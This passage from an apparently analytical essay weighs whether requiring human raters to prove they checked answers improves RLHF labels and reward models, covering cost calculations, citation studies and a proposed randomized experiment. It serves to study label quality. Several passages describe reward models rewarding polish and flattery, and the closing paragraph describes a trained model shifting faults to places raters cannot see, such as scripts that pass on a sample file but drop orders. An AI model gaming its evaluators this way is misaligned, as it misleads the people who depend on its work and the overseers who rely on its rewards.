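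Whether it matters that an agent did the checking instead of the rater depends on what the label is for. If the agent really ran both scripts, its report that one crashed is sound, though the developer could have run the same test more cheaply without a rater. But if the developer wanted to know which of two condolence letters a person would rather receive, the agent's label is worthless.

### Raters who give up

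Raters can also respond to a requirement by leaving. In Kittur's second round, people rated an average of 2.2 articles each, down from 3.6. The pay was still 5 cents, so at the median speed a rater's earnings fell from about $2 an hour to about 73 cents. Some who stopped early may have been cheats looking for easier money, but others may have concluded that careful rating was no longer worth the pay.

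Ordinary users aren't paid to rate outputs, and at most a few percent do so even when it takes a single click. Suppose 60 pleased and 40 displeased users would click, but the company then requires a sentence of explanation. If a fifth of the pleased users and three-fifths of the displeased ones comply, 12 positive and 24 negative ratings remain. Approval falls from 60% to 33% without any change in users' opinions.

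Requiring evidence would do little harm if it reduced the number of ratings equally for every answer, but some faults are easier to document than others. A user whose script crashed can paste in the error message, while one whose totals look slightly wrong may not know what to write and give up. The reward model would then learn to penalize crashes more than wrong totals, even though wrong totals can do more damage.

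Paid annotators are less likely to leave if the company pays for the extra time. The company could also let users provide the evidence with almost no effort, for instance by adding a button that runs the script and attaches the result to the rating.

### When half as many labels are worth more

Suppose proof doubles the cost of a label, so the same budget buys half as many. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more carefully people rate. If careless raters choose at random, the number of votes needed to detect a real difference is proportional to 1/e², where e is the share of careful votes. If proof multiplies the cost by k and raises the careful share from e₀ to e₁, it pays for itself when

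e₁ / e₀ > √k

If the requirement doubles the cost per vote, it is worthwhile only if the share of careful raters grows by a factor of more than about 1.41. The table shows how many votes are needed for the better answer's lead to be twice its typical random error, using a pair on which 73% of careful raters prefer that answer.

| Type of label | Share of careful votes | Votes needed | Cost (one plain label = 1) |
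|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 117 | 117 |
| With proof | 50% | 75 | 150 |
| With proof | 57% | 58 | 116 |
| With proof | 80% | 29 | 58 |

If requiring proof raises the share of careful labels only from 40% to 50%, the developer should buy plain labels. If the share rises to 57%, the two options cost about the same, and if it rises to 80%, requiring proof halves the total cost. If more than 71% of plain labels are already careful, requiring proof at double the price can't save money, because breaking even would take a careful share above 100%.

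Requiring cheaper evidence can be worthwhile even if it has a much smaller effect. Marking passages took 9% more time in CH-Wang's study, so at the same hourly pay, requiring it would be worthwhile if it raised the share of careful ratings from 40% to just 42%.

The calculation changes when careless raters share a preference. In the earlier example of a plain, correct answer and a polished, wrong one, the correct answer wins only if more than 58% of votes are careful. If 40% of plain labels are careful, no number of them is enough to establish the correct answer's lead. Requiring proof doesn't help if it raises the careful share only to 50%, because the correct answer still gets just 46% of the votes. If proof raises the share to 70%, the correct answer gets 57%, and about 230 votes would establish its lead. The same money would buy 460 plain labels, which would almost certainly put the wrong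 answer first. Labels with proof would be the better purchase even at three or four times the price of plain ones.

Both calculations consider only the raters' errors on a single pair. A reward model also has to learn from many different questions, and paying for proof would halve the number of questions covered by a developer who collects one vote per pair. That loss could outweigh the benefit of slightly more careful votes. A developer who already collects several votes per pair can avoid it by collecting fewer on each.

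A developer could pay for proof that raters checked the output only where a polished answer might hide an error, as with code, arithmetic and factual claims, and buy labels without proof for matters of tone. When two greetings differ only in warmth, raters have nothing to check, so requiring proof would only add to the cost.

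## Testing whether the requirement changes what is reinforced

A developer has to test both whether a verification requirement improves the labels and whether it changes which behavior earns reward, because either effect can show up without the other.

If careless raters click at random, the better answer already scores higher, and requiring proof of engagement only widens its lead. A developer who picks the highest-scoring answer will therefore pick the same one with or without the requirement.

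Suppose careless raters judge by polish, as in the earlier example of the plain, correct answer and the polished, wrong one. Suppose also that the better answer is the more polished one in nine pairs out of ten. Requiring proof raises the share of careful raters from 40% to 70%. The better answer's average share of the votes falls slightly, from 74.5% to 73.8%, because raters who judge by polish agree with one another more than careful raters do. In the one pair in ten where the wrong answer looks better, the correct answer's share rises from 40% to 57%, and the reward model switches to favoring it. A developer who tracked only the average would conclude that the requirement had failed.

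A limited search of preprints from 2025 onward found no experiment that randomly assigned raters to a verification requirement and then trained reward models on their labels. The Skywork experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which tools and rules for checking produced more useful labels, comes fairly close. But they introduced the tools and rules together, and they measured the reward model without training another model against it. The annotators also prioritized objective pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the gain is mainly evidence about matters of fact.

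Other projects apply a requirement to everyone, which leaves no comparison group for measuring its effect. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-operating AI agents, six graduate students had to write down their reasoning for every verdict, partly to discourage snap judgments. Labeling and review took about 800 hours.

### Two sites where people compare cited answers

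The closest existing comparison concerns citations. A link makes an answer look well researched even if the linked page doesn't support the claim. If raters check the links, only citations that support the claim should win votes.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let anyone vote on pairs of answers from AI models that search the web, and collected more than 12,000 votes. For about 780 conversations, they had an AI model split the answers into claims and judge whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley-Terry formula to see which kinds were associated with winning.

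*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did much the same with 3,000 votes from a site for questions about scientific literature. The site's first 102 raters were researchers who each had at least two publications and took an hour of training before they started.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
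| Contradicting citations | No clear effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Total number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Each figure is the change in an answer's log-odds of winning for one step on a normalized scale. In an otherwise even match, a change of 0.29 or 0.27 raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%, and a change of −0.154 lowers it to about 46%. So Search Arena's visitors favored irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while SciArena's raters were less drawn to length and preferred answers whose citations supported the text.

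Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, reanalyzed 1,534 Search Arena comparisons in which both answers cited news outlets. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets was clearly related to which answer voters chose. Voters may seldom look at the sources, but they also had few bad ones to react to, because the models rarely cited low-quality outlets.

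### Why the comparison doesn't settle the question

SciArena differs from Search Arena in its raters, questions and models. It chose and trained knowledgeable raters, which is different from requiring each rater to prove they opened the cited papers. A specialist might recognize a misquoted paper from memory, without opening it.

The two platforms also generated answers differently. Both models in a SciArena pair received the same passages from the literature and wrote in plain text. Search Arena's models ran their own searches, so an answer with many citations, including some irrelevant ones, may have come from a more thorough search, and visitors could have had good reason to prefer it.

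The type of question alone could explain why length influences votes less on SciArena than on Search Arena. For simple factual lookups on Search Arena, the length figure is 0.156, close to SciArena's 0.141. Most SciArena questions ask for more than a simple fact, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that the figure can fall by half on a single site under the same voting rules. The normalized scales may also differ. If SciArena's answers varied less in length, one step on its scale would cover fewer words, and its figure would be smaller even if raters on both sites valued each extra word equally.

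*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena votes, accounting for which models wrote the answers, the subject, and how much each answer contained that the other didn't. An answer that led by one standard deviation in source diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while an answer that led by one standard deviation in total citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. Length had no clear effect. Even for votes from the same site, the apparent effect of length depends on what else the analysis accounts for.

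Hou and colleagues also examined 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which PhD-level raters judged answers to scientific questions. These raters penalized mismatches between citations and the reference list by 10.1 points per standard deviation and favored longer answers by 21.4 points, so raters who pay attention to citations can still be strongly drawn to length. However, every comparison was between the same two models, so the preference for length may partly reflect a preference for whichever model wrote better answers. Raters can also spot a missing entry in a reference list without opening any sources. The raters in both datasets had access to the sources, but we can't tell from the votes who used them. Hou and colleagues stress that their results are correlations.

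In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no links, one link or five. Links increased trust, even when they were random links taken from other participants' questions.

Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links. Answers with random links that someone had looked at averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers with no links, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that an irrelevant citation stops raising trust once a person looks at it. However, the researchers randomized only the links. Participants chose whether to look at them, and those who already doubted an answer were probably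 more likely to look. The study also measured trust in one answer at a time, which may not predict which of two answers people would choose.

### Which behaviors should change

A requirement can change what a reward model learns about a behavior only if checking gives raters new information and they care about what they find. The predicted effect therefore differs by behavior.

| Behavior | What a rater can learn by checking | Expected effect on its reward |
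|---|---|---|
| Code that fails | The error message or the wrong output | Large fall |
| False claims | A reliable source that contradicts the claim | Fall, but smaller for claims that are hard to look up |
| Unsupported citations | That the cited page doesn't contain the claim | Fall, if raters must quote the passage |
| Agreement with a user's false belief | That the belief is false | Some fall, if the user accepts the evidence |
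| Praise and other flattery | Usually nothing new | Little change |
| Tone and matters of taste | Usually nothing new | Little change |

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence about an objective matter from raters who extend the designers' own judgments to new cases. One of its examples of evidence is a DeepMind project that asked raters whether a chatbot had broken rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". A rater can document a violation by marking the sentence that gives the advice. If a rater marks a sentence as cold, the mark proves only that they read it, since another careful reader may find the same sentence pleasantly direct.

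The same reasoning suggests a way to tell whether people reward flattery because they don't check or because they enjoy it. To test the first explanation, raters would compare two answers, one of which endorses a user's mistake about tax law. A rater who looks up the rule will see that this answer is wrong. To test the second, one of the answers would overpraise a mediocre poem, which leaves the rater nothing to look up. If a requirement reduces the reward for endorsing the mistake but not for praising the poem, both explanations are partly right.

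### How to run the experiment

Researchers would recruit raters with a single job description, then randomly assign them to three groups that all judge the same pairs.

| Group | What raters must do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rating | Choose the better answer |
| Extra time | Keep each pair open for as long as raters in the proof group typically take, then choose |
| Proof required | Submit evidence from both answers, such as program output or a quoted source passage, then choose |

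The extra-time group is necessary because supplying proof slows people down, as it did in Kittur's Wikipedia experiment. If raters with extra time do just as well, a developer can use a timer and skip the proof. All three groups should have the same search engine and button for running code, so that the experiment doesn't partly measure the value of the tools. Hourly pay would keep raters in the slower groups from earning less per hour.

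Some people will still quit, probably more in the proof group. Researchers could have everyone do a short round of ordinary rating before assigning them to groups, then check whether the people who quit were less careful from the start. If they were, some of the improvement comes from losing careless raters. A company with plenty of applicants might welcome that, but a company that relies on its own users can't replace the ones who quit.

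Experts would also prepare planted pairs for each behavior in the table of predictions. For errors of fact and code, the better answer should look worse in half the pairs, so that the researchers can detect a preference for polish. Pairs that differ only in taste have no correct answer, so the researchers would check whether the three groups choose differently. The raters would judge some of the planted pairs, to test the labels. The researchers would keep the rest out of training, to test the reward models.

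They would then train a reward model on each group's labels, with the same starting model and settings. If the groups have equal numbers of labels, any consistent difference between the models comes from the content of the labels. If the groups' labels cost the same in total instead, the comparison shows which kind of label a developer should buy. For example, if proof doubles the price, that might mean comparing 20,000 ordinary labels with 10,000 that include proof. Two training runs can differ by luck, so it would be better to train several reward models for each group than just one.

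Careful labeling is slow. The professional annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, could use any tools they needed to check facts. They finished about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or about one every 12 minutes. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons would take one person about 250 working days.

Finally, the researchers would train a language model against each reward model and have experts audit its answers without knowing which group's labels trained the reward model. They should do this with both light and heavy optimization, because flaws in the reward do more damage as optimization increases.

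The audit could be expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered its expert annotators $250 an hour. At that rate, if an expert needs ten minutes per answer, auditing 300 answers from each of three models would cost $37,500, or $112,500 with three experts per answer. The project improved agreement by telling annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, an instruction that would suit this audit too. AI judges would be cheaper, but the four that Hou and colleagues tested didn't penalize mismatched citations as clearly as human raters did.

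### How many judgments it would take

To compare how often two groups of raters choose the correct answer, p and q, the number of judgments per group is about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

With this constant, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level).

| Choice rates to tell apart | Judgments per group |
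|---|---|
| 57% and 40% | About 140 |
| 57% and 48% | About 480 |
| 55% and 50% | About 1,560 |

The 57% and 40% come from the earlier example of the polished, wrong answer, where 70% and 40% of votes, respectively, were careful. For those rates the formula gives 132, and a stricter version gives 146. The middle row shows why the extra-time group makes the experiment larger. If extra time alone raised the careful share to 55%, the correct answer would get about 48% of that group's votes, and researchers would need several times as many judgments to show that proof adds anything beyond extra time. Testing all three groups against one another, with a standard correction for the extra comparisons, raises each figure by about a third.

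These figures assume independent judgments. If each rater judges 20 pairs and the errors of any one rater correlate at 0.1, the experiment needs 2.9 times as many judgments, or about 400 instead of 140. The judgments should also cover many pairs, because a result from one pair of scripts may not hold for others.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, shows how often ordinary comparisons are too close to settle with few judgments. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena, 17.6% had win rates within 10 percentage points of an even split. On BigCodeArena, where people see the code run, the share was 41%. Planted pairs need fewer judgments because researchers can choose ones on which careful and careless raters should differ widely.

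A reward model ranks the same pair the same way every time, so testing it requires many different pairs, not repeated votes on one. Suppose two reward models each rank 400 planted pairs and disagree on 60. If the model trained with proof ranks 40 of those 60 correctly, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only a little over 1% of the time.

Existing sites could run a smaller version of this experiment. Search Arena could require a random half of its visitors to open a cited page from each answer before voting. If checking matters, the figure for irrelevant citations should fall well below 0.27 in that half, while the figure for supporting citations should stay about as high. BigCodeArena could do the reverse and hide the running programs from a random half of its visitors. Zhuo and colleagues already record how visitors interact with the programs, so they could also see how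 thoroughly the other half tested them. Either experiment would show whether the votes change, but the researchers would still have to train reward models on those votes to learn whether the rewards change too.

### Results that would count against the requirement

If raters who supply proof do no better on the planted pairs than raters given extra time, developers should pay for the extra time and drop the proof requirement. If the labels improve but the reward models still favor the same answers, the requirement has reduced random error without changing which behavior is rewarded. A developer might still want that, but could probably get it by buying more ordinary labels. If requiring proof helps when the number of labels is equal but not when spending is equal, it works but costs too much.

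Finding no difference counts against the requirement only if the experiment was large enough to detect one. With 140 judgments per group, researchers would miss a real difference between 55% and 50% about 87% of the time. Unchanged rewards for tone or praise wouldn't count against the requirement either, but a clear rise in the reward for flattery would.

The worst result would be a reward model that does better on the planted pairs but produces a language model with just as many serious faults as before. This could happen if the faults shifted to kinds that the required proof doesn't cover. A model could learn to write scripts that run perfectly on the sample file but drop every order without a postcode, or to quote its sources accurately but leave out an important warning. More planted pairs of the same kinds wouldn't reveal this, so the experts who audit the answers should look for any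 serious fault, including ones that no rater had to document.
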